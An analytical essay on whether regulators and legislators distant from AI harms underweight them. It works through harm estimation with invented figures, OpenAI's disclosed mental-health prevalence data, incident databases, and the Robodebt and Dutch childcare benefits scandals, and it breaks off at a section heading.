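# Why decision makers far from a harm underweight it, and what this means for AI oversight

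## Who is far from the harms of deployed AI, and what underweighting means

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels to the person thinking about it. Psychologists have long suspected that people give distant harms less weight than near ones. This possibility matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who write and enforce its rules rarely meet anyone an AI system has hurt. They sit on oversight bodies, which are groups with power to set, enforce or change rules for AI systems already in use, such as legislative committees, regulators and companies' safety boards. Experiments can test whether distance makes these bodies take harms too lightly. They can also test whether victims' testimony, a concrete scenario or statistics bring the bodies' judgment closest to the facts, which is a practical question for anyone who has to brief them.

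Suppose a man with epilepsy asks a general-purpose chatbot how to stop taking his medication. The chatbot gives him a one-week schedule, which is far too fast, and he has a seizure on the sixth day.

He is closest to the harm, though he may not know that the schedule caused it. His sister found him on the floor and read the conversation on his phone that evening. Three weeks later, a reviewer at the company reads the flagged conversation, without his name. The transcript stops before the seizure, so the reviewer doesn't learn that it happened. The regulator gets a quarterly return in which the case, if anyone reported it, is one of 212 complaints under "health information". The legislator has a two-page note with one line about unsafe medical advice from chatbots, and next week she will vote on a bill that would take effect in two years.

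Psychologists distinguish four kinds of distance: in time, in space, in social terms (how unfamiliar or different the other person is) and in likelihood. The legislator is distant in all four ways. Her bill would prevent seizures that are years away, mostly outside her district, among people she will never meet, and any particular seizure might never happen. The others are close in some ways and distant in others. The regulator may live two streets from the man but know him only from a complaint. The reviewer may be on another continent but read his questions exactly as he typed them.

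### Distance, information and incentive

Information is also lost between the person harmed and the legislature. The legislator does not know how many such seizures there are, and she has much else to read. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the year before. What she learns also depends on whom committees consult. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the published reports of 18 US state AI committees. New Jersey's committee had drawn on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of British members of parliament, only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

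Incentives to fix the harm also weaken with distance. The sister wants the chatbot fixed. The reviewer's salary comes from the company that sells it, and the legislator answers to voters who may care more about other issues. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a poll of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters that November, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who shares that expectation can believe everything in her briefing note and still spend the week on the cost of living.

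Now suppose she has an accurate count of the seizures and a safe seat. If she still gives the seizures less weight than the count warrants because they feel remote, distance itself is causing the error. These causes call for different remedies. Better incident reporting supplies a missing count, and liability or public pressure can change an incentive. Presenting the harm differently addresses only the error that remains after both.

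### Underweighting and calibration

Underweighting a harm means giving it less weight in a judgment or decision than its reference value warrants. The reference value is the best available estimate of the harm's size, with its uncertainty. The sister's view can't be the standard, because being close to a harm can also distort judgment. She may want chatbots barred from answering medical questions altogether, giving little thought to people who got good advice from one.

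A regulator can underweight a harm by underestimating it, for example by putting the number of injuries at a tenth of the best estimate. She can also know the right number but ignore it when she decides where to send her inspectors. Voting against a new rule is not underweighting in itself, because a legislator may know exactly how many people a chatbot hurts and think that the rule would not help them or would do more harm than good.

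*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes a 2019 Idaho hearing on a bill about software that scores defendants before trial. A witness for the state's criminal defense attorneys, who opposed the bill, called the trouble with algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" and thought the existing bail system's bias against people without money mattered more. Legislators later dropped the requirement that the tools be free of bias and passed a bill about public access to the data. The witness may have discounted a harm because it seemed hypothetical, or he may have ranked the two harms correctly. An outsider can't tell which without an estimate of how often the tools misjudged people and with what consequences.

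Calibration is how closely a body's judgments of a harm's frequency and severity match the reference value. (Forecasters use the word more narrowly, for whether the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) It is not the same thing as concern. Say the reference value for serious injuries after bad medical advice from a chatbot is 40 a year per million users, and two committees hear the same witness:

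- Committee A's estimate rises from 10 to 38.
- Committee B's estimate rises from 35 to 400.

Both committees are now more concerned, but Committee A's error has shrunk from 30 to 2, while Committee B's has grown from 5 to 360. Committee B might ban medical answers outright, which would also block the chatbot answers that send people to hospital in time. A briefer who asks only whether the witness moved the members would count both sessions as successes, and the second as the greater one.

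Researchers usually offer three explanations for why distance would lower the weight people give a harm. According to construal level theory, people think of far-off events abstractly and lose the details that would convey how bad a harm is. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to help one specific person more than unnamed people, which would put the regulator's 212 complainants at a disadvantage against one named man. According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, emotional reactions can differ from a reasoned assessment of a risk and override it, so a harm that stirs little feeling gets little weight whatever the figures are.

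### Whether officials underrate AI risks at all

All three explanations assume that decision makers far from a harm underweight it. The surveys of officials do not establish this and, taken at face value, are evidence against it.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials of US counties, municipalities and townships, one of 524 people in 2022 and one of a fresh sample of 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two. The officials gave their expectations for 2025 to 2050. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Smaller majorities expected weaker data security (64%), more political polarization (59%) and a weaker US democracy (53%). Most were hopeful about innovation (62%) and about local transport and infrastructure (51%). The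 share who expected AI to worsen mental health, the item closest to the harms of chatbots, is 63% in the paper's summary but 49% in its results.

The officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two years. Their answers about particular harms, such as surveillance and job losses, showed no statistically significant change, although negative answers to a separate question about AI's overall effect up to 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. Willingness to act evidently depends on more than how much harm a person expects.

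State legislators gave similar answers. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices took part, a response rate of about 2%. Of the two statements offered, 73% chose the one holding that "AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern" over one that played the risks down, with Democrats and Republicans only six points apart. That share is high even if, as is likely, people who answer an unsolicited survey about AI care more about AI than their colleagues do. Yet only 45% would have supported a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products.

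None of this can show underweighting or rule it out, mainly because of the form of the questions. Hatz and colleagues asked for a direction of change, on a five-point scale from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase" (or from "strongly worsen" to "strongly improve"). An official who ticks "strongly increase" for surveillance may expect a rise of half or a rise of a hundredfold, so the same tick could come from someone who underrates the harm, overrates it or has it about right. The period running to 2050 adds to the problem, because nobody has a firm reference value for it, and Hatz and colleagues point out that most policymakers have no training in forecasting. Around a fifth of respondents chose "I don't know" on AI's local effects on inequality and on bias.

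An official can also give every item on a questionnaire the highest rating for concern without having to choose among them, as a budget would require. The weight a person gives to a harm shows only when something else has to give way, as it did in Idaho. Among state legislators, 73% called the risks a major concern, but 45% would have backed mandatory risk assessments. This gap suggests that some legislators gave the risks less weight than their stated concern implied, though they may have had good reasons to dislike that particular remedy.

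*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, about 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Among those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of a catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable.

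This hardly looks like complacency. Still, the 61% comes from comparing each respondent's estimate with that respondent's own tolerance, and neither is a reference value. The spread of the answers on loss of control is more informative. The middle half ran from 15% to 75%, so about a quarter of respondents answered 15% or less and about a quarter answered 75% or more. Whatever the best estimate is, it must be at least 30 points away from one of those two groups. Many of these practitioners are therefore badly calibrated on this question, but we can't tell from their answers whether they are too high or too low.

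The same survey gives a reason to doubt that worry always fades with distance. About 70% of respondents thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised because she hears much less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a wet lab. This is one person's impression, and it concerns distance from the lab, not from victims. But if she is right, people further from the work were more likely to see danger in it, and either group could be more accurate about the risk.

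The nearest thing to evidence of underweighting comes from documents that officials wrote for their work rather than from polls. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each of the 18 state committee reports on how deeply it discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine sectors, giving zero for no mention, one for a passing mention and two for a substantial discussion. Benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 for government services, while risks scored 21. For health, the scores were 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

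That imbalance is real, but it doesn't show that the reports give risks less space than the facts warrant, and in farming the benefits may deserve the extra room. Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with a repository of risks drawn from 65 research documents, and found that the reports covered some risks less often than the research did and others more often. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 57% of the research documents but only 16% of the reports. Systems that work worse for some groups of people than for others, a familiar fault of deployed AI, came up in 17% of the documents and half of the reports. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the research documents were selected for cataloguing risks. How often researchers write about a harm is also a poor guide to how often it happens.

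A proper test of underweighting would start from a harm that has already occurred, such as injuries last year among the users of one chatbot. Someone with access to the records would estimate the number of injuries, and members of an oversight body would give their own estimate before seeing it. The members would also say what they would give up to prevent the injuries. None of these surveys included such a question, and for most of the harms they covered, nobody could have supplied a figure to check the answers against.

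## Setting a reference value for a harm

We could tell that Committee A had improved and Committee B had got worse only because the example gave the correct figure, 40 serious injuries a year per million users. Experiments that compare ways of presenting a harm need such a figure too. If testimony raises people's estimates and statistics lower them, we can't tell which is misleading without a figure to compare them with. Someone therefore has to estimate the harm before the experiment, preferably someone who has not yet heard the testimony.

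### The four terms of the estimate

A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

harm per year = people exposed × rate of the event × share attributable to the system × severity

Suppose the chatbot that gave the man with epilepsy his schedule has 20 million users. An analyst might fill in the terms like this (all the figures are invented):

| Term | Meaning here | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
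| People exposed | Users a year who ask how to reduce or stop a prescribed medicine | 400,000 | 320,000 to 500,000 |
| Rate of the event | Share of them who suffer a serious injury from the change within a month | 1% | 0.5% to 2% |
| Attributable share | Share of those injuries that would not have happened without the chatbot | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Severity | Healthy years of life lost per injury | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

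The first two terms give 4,000 injuries a year. The third reduces that to 800, or 40 per million users. The fourth converts the 800 injuries into 80 lost years of healthy life, so that a regulator can compare them with a rarer, fatal harm.

The attributable share is usually the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without the system. In this example, 3,200 of the 4,000 people would have come to harm anyway, perhaps by following a web forum or their own guess. The share can also be negative. If 4,400 people would have been injured without the chatbot, it prevents a net 400 injuries a year. That net figure could combine 600 injuries the chatbot caused with 1,000 it prevented. A regulator would want to know both numbers, since a good fix might eliminate the 600 injuries while still preventing the other 1,000.

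The ranges multiply too. Using every low value gives 8 injuries per million users, and using every high value gives 200. This is too wide if the errors are independent, because three separate estimates are unlikely all to be badly wrong in the same direction. The usual shortcut treats each range as a factor. Exposure could be off by a factor of 1.25, and the rate and the attributable share by a factor of 2 each. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each factor, squares the logarithms, adds them, takes the square root and converts back:

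exp(√(0.22² + 0.69² + 0.69²)) ≈ 2.7

Dividing and multiplying 40 by 2.7 gives a range of about 15 to 110. If one anxious analyst guessed all three terms, the errors are probably in the same direction, so the wider range is safer.

The width of the range limits what anyone can conclude about a committee. Committee A moved from 10, below the range, to 38, inside it. Committee B ended at 400, far above it. If a third committee had moved from 30 to 60, nobody could say whether its judgment had improved, because both values are inside the range.

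### What the 1.2 million figure counts

OpenAI has published figures that fill in part of the formula for a much graver harm. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company gave only percentages, which affects how large the problem sounds. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the percentage to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and arrived at 1.2 million people.

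OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding them counts some people twice. The summary line of Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each of those two groups has about 1.2 million people, so the total is between 1.2 million, if the groups are identical, and 2.4 million, if nobody is in both.

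The 1.2 million are people who showed signs of being suicidal while using ChatGPT, and neither that figure nor the others count people harmed by the chatbot. The 1.2 million could serve as the first term of the formula, people exposed, but it covers only one week. If the percentages and the user base stayed constant for a year, the annual number would be 1.2 million if the same people appeared every week and 62 million if they were new each time. The actual number is somewhere between, and we can't work it out from the weekly figure.

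The disclosure has no figure for the second term, the rate at which these people went on to attempt suicide or die. It also has no figure for how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65% in real use, but that could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If those were rates per person, the first would leave 42,000 people a week with a bad answer and the second 4,200.

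OpenAI's updated model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The remaining 9% therefore also can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate that 108,000 people were handled badly. The standard itself is uncertain, since clinicians who rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

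There is no estimate of the attributable share, the part of the harm that ChatGPT causes. People become suicidal for many reasons, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users regardless of its effect on them. ChatGPT may have saved some of their lives by directing them to a helpline and left others worse off by agreeing with their hopelessness. Researchers would need a comparison group to estimate the net effect. For example, a company introducing a new safeguard in stages could choose at random who gets it first, then compare medical emergencies among users with and without it. The company would need health records, because a transcript rarely shows what happened after the conversation ended.

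The last term, severity, would have to distinguish between a death, a suicide attempt that the person survived, and a night of deeper despair.

Later publications report more on ChatGPT's responses than on their consequences. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) contains no new prevalence figure. It reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but again omits the starting rate. In August the research organization Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Tests like these can narrow the estimate of how often a system responds badly, but they can't supply a rate of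 injury because the users are simulated.

*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report of failures in a safeguard for teenagers, along with OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of its product. A missed alert is one step closer to an injury than a bad answer in a test, but to count it as harm, an analyst would still have to know what the parents could have done and what happened to the child.

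### False alarms and missed cases

The 0.15% is uncertain because it depends on how accurately OpenAI's system detects the conversations. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms when real cases are rare.

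Take a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, really are showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. Using invented accuracy figures, suppose the detector has a recall (sensitivity) of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it correctly passes over 99.9% of everyone else.

- It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases and misses 150.
- It also flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 1,000 people.
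- Of roughly 2,350 flags, 1,350 are right, which is about 57%.

This detector would flag 0.23% of users when the true figure is 0.15%. An analyst who knows its accuracy can correct for that, but OpenAI did not publish its detector's accuracy or explain whether it had corrected the 0.15%. Suppose it had not, and that 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged. With the detector above, the true share p would satisfy

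0.9p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.0015

which gives p ≈ 0.056%, or about 445,000 people out of 800 million instead of 1.2 million. If the specificity were 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the answer would be about 890,000. A change of a twentieth of a percentage point doubles the count, which is why OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its figures.

The figure could also be too low. A detector that raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases would give a figure of 1.2 million when the true one was 2.4 million.

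Reviewers can check precision fairly easily by reading a few hundred random flags and counting the mistakes. Recall is much harder to check because the missed cases are among the unflagged users. In the illustration, a reviewer would have to read the conversations of about 6,650 unflagged users to find one missed case. OpenAI may have few people to spare for this. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to review.

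### What incident databases can supply

An analyst without access to a company's records might use a public database of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, catalogues harms and near harms from deployed AI, mostly from press reports. By early November 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1814. Entry 1814, which closely resembles the case of the man with epilepsy, concerns a woman in Seattle who died after ChatGPT allegedly guided her through reducing her seizure medication.

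The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*), which listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,991 two months earlier.

The two totals differ more than tenfold, largely because the projects use different methods and count different things. People edit the first database, while the second uses software to gather events from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that its supplier processes over 150,000 articles a day. The OECD's total also includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. Hazards dated December 1 included a plan to put a data center in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices.

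Even a list of only real injuries would not give a rate, because it doesn't show how much the systems were used. Suppose the robotaxi crashes in a database rise by half in a year while robotaxi journeys triple. Crashes per journey have halved, but a legislator who sees only the list will think the cars are getting more dangerous.

The amount of harm also varies from entry to entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July. One concerns a Florida couple whom scammers tried to cheat with a fake picture of their missing puppy. Another covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake. A third concerns an earthquake warning system that reportedly failed to send urgent alerts to millions of people.

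The contents of both collections also depend on what the press and the collections' own editors pay attention to. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local news for earlier cases, so Kosovo takes up a large part of the batch. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occur. His previous roundup had 109 entries, many from similar searches of Balkan news sources. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but more AI use, more press interest and more diligent editors would all produce a rise. The counts for earlier years also keep being updated, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

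Some harms are hard to record as entries in an incident database. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record it as one incident or as one for every family, and they can't say exactly when it began or ended. When a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of error can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way, and newspapers will never report most of these cases. Harms spread thinly across a whole society may not be noticeable in any one person's life.

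The databases contain proof that a kind of harm can happen, with some account of how. Based on the Seattle case, a regulator can ask a company how many users sought help with reducing a medicine and what happened to them. An analyst can also use a count of verified cases as a minimum, provided that they remove near harms and allegations that turned out to be false.

The entries can also help a little with severity. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each entry in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. But the levels only rank harms by severity, so using them in the formula requires a further judgment about how many injuries at one level are as bad as one injury at the next. The ratings also inherit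 the bias of voluntary reporting, which legal duties to report incidents might reduce.

### Whose harm counts for how much

So far, the severity term gives a healthy year the same value no matter who loses it. This is a moral choice that better data cannot settle.

One alternative gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. Suppose one fault in a chatbot causes the loss of 80 healthy years among people who are mostly well, and another causes the loss of 60 among people with severe mental illness. The first fault ranks higher if every year counts equally, but the second scores 90 and moves ahead if a year lost by someone badly off counts 1.5 times as much. The argument for the extra weight is that the same loss takes more from a person who has little left. But nobody has found a principled way to choose 1.5 over 1.2, which would keep the first fault ahead, and a body that uses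 the weight will sometimes accept a greater total loss of health.

The other alternative gives more weight to identified people than to statistical victims, who are known only as part of a number. The economist Thomas Schelling made the contrast famous in 1968 when he observed that the public would send money to a named child who needed an operation, but would hardly react to news that worse hospitals would cause slightly more deaths. Whether people really behave this way is a question for experiments, separate from the philosophical question of whether they should.

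Suppose a company's safety board can pay for only one of two measures. It can send help to a particular user who will almost certainly die tonight without it. Or it can fix a fault, which would cut the risk of death for each of a million other users from three in a million to one in a million and save two lives on average. A board that weighs expected harm equally in both cases would choose the fix.

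Those who would save the one user can argue that he has far more to lose than anyone else. He would lose almost his whole chance of living, while each of the others would lose a two-in-a-million chance, a risk most of them would accept for a minor convenience. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualist view, a policy must be justifiable to each person separately, and many small objections do not add up to a large one. If the board compares objections before anyone knows who will die, his is by far the strongest. They can also argue that saving him is fairer, because it seems worse for one person to carry nearly all of a risk than for a million people to share it.

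The reply is that statistical victims are real people whose names we don't yet know. If the board leaves the fault alone, about two more users will probably die, and each will lose as much as the man would. Some contractualists therefore compare objections after the harm has happened, when those users' objections are as strong as his. There is about a 14% chance that the fix would save nobody, but a board that favors the identified person in a thousand such choices can expect about a thousand more deaths than one that always chooses the fix. If the users had to choose a policy before knowing who would be in danger, each would have a better chance of surviving under the policy that saves more people.

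Giving weight to identity also has odd consequences. Whether a victim is identified often depends on having a persistent relative or a good lawyer, and a regulator could make a harm count for less by not opening the complaint files. Most careful defenders of the rescue avoid this problem by giving weight to the concentration of risk instead of the name, so the man would have the same claim if the board knew only his account number.

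That defense gives little reason to weigh a named victim more heavily in a debate over new rules. A new rule can't undo the injury a witness describes or save the child a bereaved parent speaks for. The people it would protect are nearly all statistical, and so are those who would lose useful advice if it went too far. A strong claim to rescue matters when a company learns that a user is in danger tonight, but it gives a legislature no reason to count next year's unnamed victims for less than a named one.

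A body can keep its weights separate from the facts, whichever weights it chooses. Two members can agree that a chatbot causes 800 injuries a year but disagree about how much extra weight the worst-off deserve, without either being miscalibrated. The body needs to record the weights before the hearing. If a member first settles on a weight of 1.5 after listening to a witness with severe mental illness, nobody can tell whether the testimony changed the member's principles or only their mood.

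## Checking whether reports of harm reach the decision makers

A regulator whose estimate falls far below the reference value may be reasoning well from the reports she has received. Suppose again that a chatbot's advice on medicines causes 800 serious injuries a year, and that 30 of them have been reported to her. If she puts the harm at 30, the cause is missing information rather than a bias in her thinking. Or she may know about all 800 but give a low estimate because her minister would rather not know. A briefer should rule out both explanations first, because memos, complaint logs and budgets make them easier to check than any theory about how distance affects the mind.

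### How 800 injuries become 30

Reports disappear in stages, and the losses multiply. If a quarter of the injured people suspect the chatbot, a quarter of those complain, and the company's staff pass on 60% of the complaints, the regulator receives

800 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 30

None of these (invented) rates would look scandalous by itself.

People can't report a system they don't know about or don't suspect. A tenant rejected by a scoring program may get only a form letter. The man with epilepsy knew he had used a chatbot, but he could easily blame the seizure on his illness. Victims may also think they are alone, as many British subpostmasters did when the Post Office's Horizon software showed false shortfalls in their accounts.

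Front-line staff may notice the same error repeatedly but have nobody to tell, or have a manager who counts only closed cases. Summaries then remove most of the detail from what does get reported. A legislator who reads "212 complaints, health information" can't tell that anyone had a seizure. Sometimes nobody is responsible for combining the evidence. The company has the conversation, the hospital has the patient, and the medicines regulator has authority over the drug but not over a chatbot's advice about it.

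A regulator who receives 30 injury reports, and knows that only about one injury in 27 is reported to her, can estimate that there were about 810 injuries. If she still treats 30 as the total, the mistake is her own. Even a report that reaches an official intact can lead to no action if the people harmed are poor, young or few, because the official risks very little by ignoring them.

### Robodebt

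Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to reclaim social security payments. The law tied each payment to what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office had only totals from employers, often for a whole year. The system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income.

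Take a woman who earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system concludes that she received too much:

(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 fortnights = A$2,600

She owes nothing, but she gets a demand for A$2,600, possibly with a 10% penalty on top.

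To escape the debt, she had to prove what she had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview these details come from, written by a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to compel evidence. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 income discrepancies a year by hand, but from September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week.

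*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

**What the cabinet did not learn.** The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind them. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with that law. The warning reached two ministers in a February 2015 memo, which noted that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the memo. The version of the plan that went to the cabinet in March did not mention averaging. It claimed that no new legislation was necessary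 and that the way officials assessed income would not change.

This information never reached most of the cabinet, and at least one official helped keep it from them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services by telling its staff that the revised plan would not use averaging.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The royal commission held that he had read the February memo and should have asked why the legal problem had vanished. The anti-corruption commission replied that ministers had to rely on their departments. His portfolio alone had 51 proposals in that budget round, and ministers worked from finance department summaries, usually paying little attention to the full documents. It added that by late March the experts at Social Services had come to believe that averaging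 was lawful, so they would probably have reassured him if he had asked. If that is right, asking them would not have recovered the missing warning, though an independent legal opinion very likely would have.

The royal commission found that, through 2016, briefings to the minister still left out staff concerns and system faults, and instead gave him material for promoting the Robodebt scheme's success (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

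That changed around the new year, when newspapers published many accounts of false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service also wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining what was wrong with averaging. On January 10, 2017, Tudge learned that a long-serving employee had told a journalist about incorrect debts. Within 15 minutes he had dictated a response that did not address the employee's claims. The scheme ran for nearly three more years. The royal commission concluded that Tudge knew it was issuing inaccurate debt notices.

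From then on, the main failure was that decision makers disregarded information they had received. The information was concrete and included named people and their families. The incentives are enough to explain much of what followed. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, ministers had promised to be tough on welfare cheats, and managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. Distance may also have made the victims easier to ignore, but the inquiries were not designed to separate its effect from that of the incentives.

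Officials also produced false reassurance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office when it investigated the scheme in early 2017. In his report that April, the Ombudsman raised no objection to the scheme's legality, and ministers cited the report against later critics. Meanwhile, tribunal members were ruling that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected the individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them.

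Some questions remain open. The royal commission could not establish how many of the recovered debts were smaller than the cost of collecting them. It blamed the head of Human Services for stopping the consultancy PwC from delivering a critical report, but the anti-corruption commission thought it more likely that one of her subordinates had done so.

The government refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. It then paid about A$112 million under a first settlement and agreed in a second to pay A$475 million more in compensation. About 125,000 people registered for the second, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than a third of the number who received unlawful debts, so counting the people who come forward would greatly understate how many were affected, even with money on offer. Services Australia expects payments for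 individually assessed claims to begin in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which address particular points where information was lost. It recommended that legal advice accompany proposals to the cabinet, that front-line staff have a way to report problems, and that senior executives spend time serving the public. It also recommended that departments tell people when a computer makes decisions about them. These measures would have helped in 2015 and 2016, but less so in 2017, when ministers already had the warnings.

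### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and account for their spending later. For years, the tax authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent could not document a small part of that spending. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not show that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to return it all. The authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch data protection regulator found this use of citizenship discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

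Much of the information never reached the people who needed it. Parents could not find out which document was missing from their file, let alone that a model had scored them. The committee also criticized how the finance ministry had informed parliament and the courts.

But senior officials had a clear warning by March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. In August, the National Ombudsman publicly called for compensation for 232 families, so after that even members of parliament could not claim to be unaware of the problem. Many of them had demanded a crackdown on benefit fraud, and parliament had passed the law behind the harsh recoveries. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

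The committee did not say how many families the model had singled out, as opposed to those whom officials pursued for using a suspect childcare agency. So the share of the harm that the algorithm caused is unknown, although people often cite the case as an algorithmic scandal.

After 2020, the ministry seems to have made the opposite error. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people closely involved in assessing claims. They said the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored years of warnings about this in internal memos. The mistake also delayed help for real victims.

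The ministry disregarded evidence that families were innocent when voters wanted fraudsters caught, and later disregarded evidence that some claims were unfounded, once voters wanted victims paid. Its officials were no closer to the families in the second period than in the first, which suggests that incentives mattered more than distance. Another possibility is that the victims had become familiar from television by then, and that sympathy pushed the judgments too far. The record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the ministry had the warnings in either case.

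Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. The foundation that handles many of the claims for additional damages completes about 300 a month and needs to reach at least 675 to meet the target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The number of people with a claim may also grow. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one wronged parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling with the government in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

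### Who is in the room when legislators draft the rules

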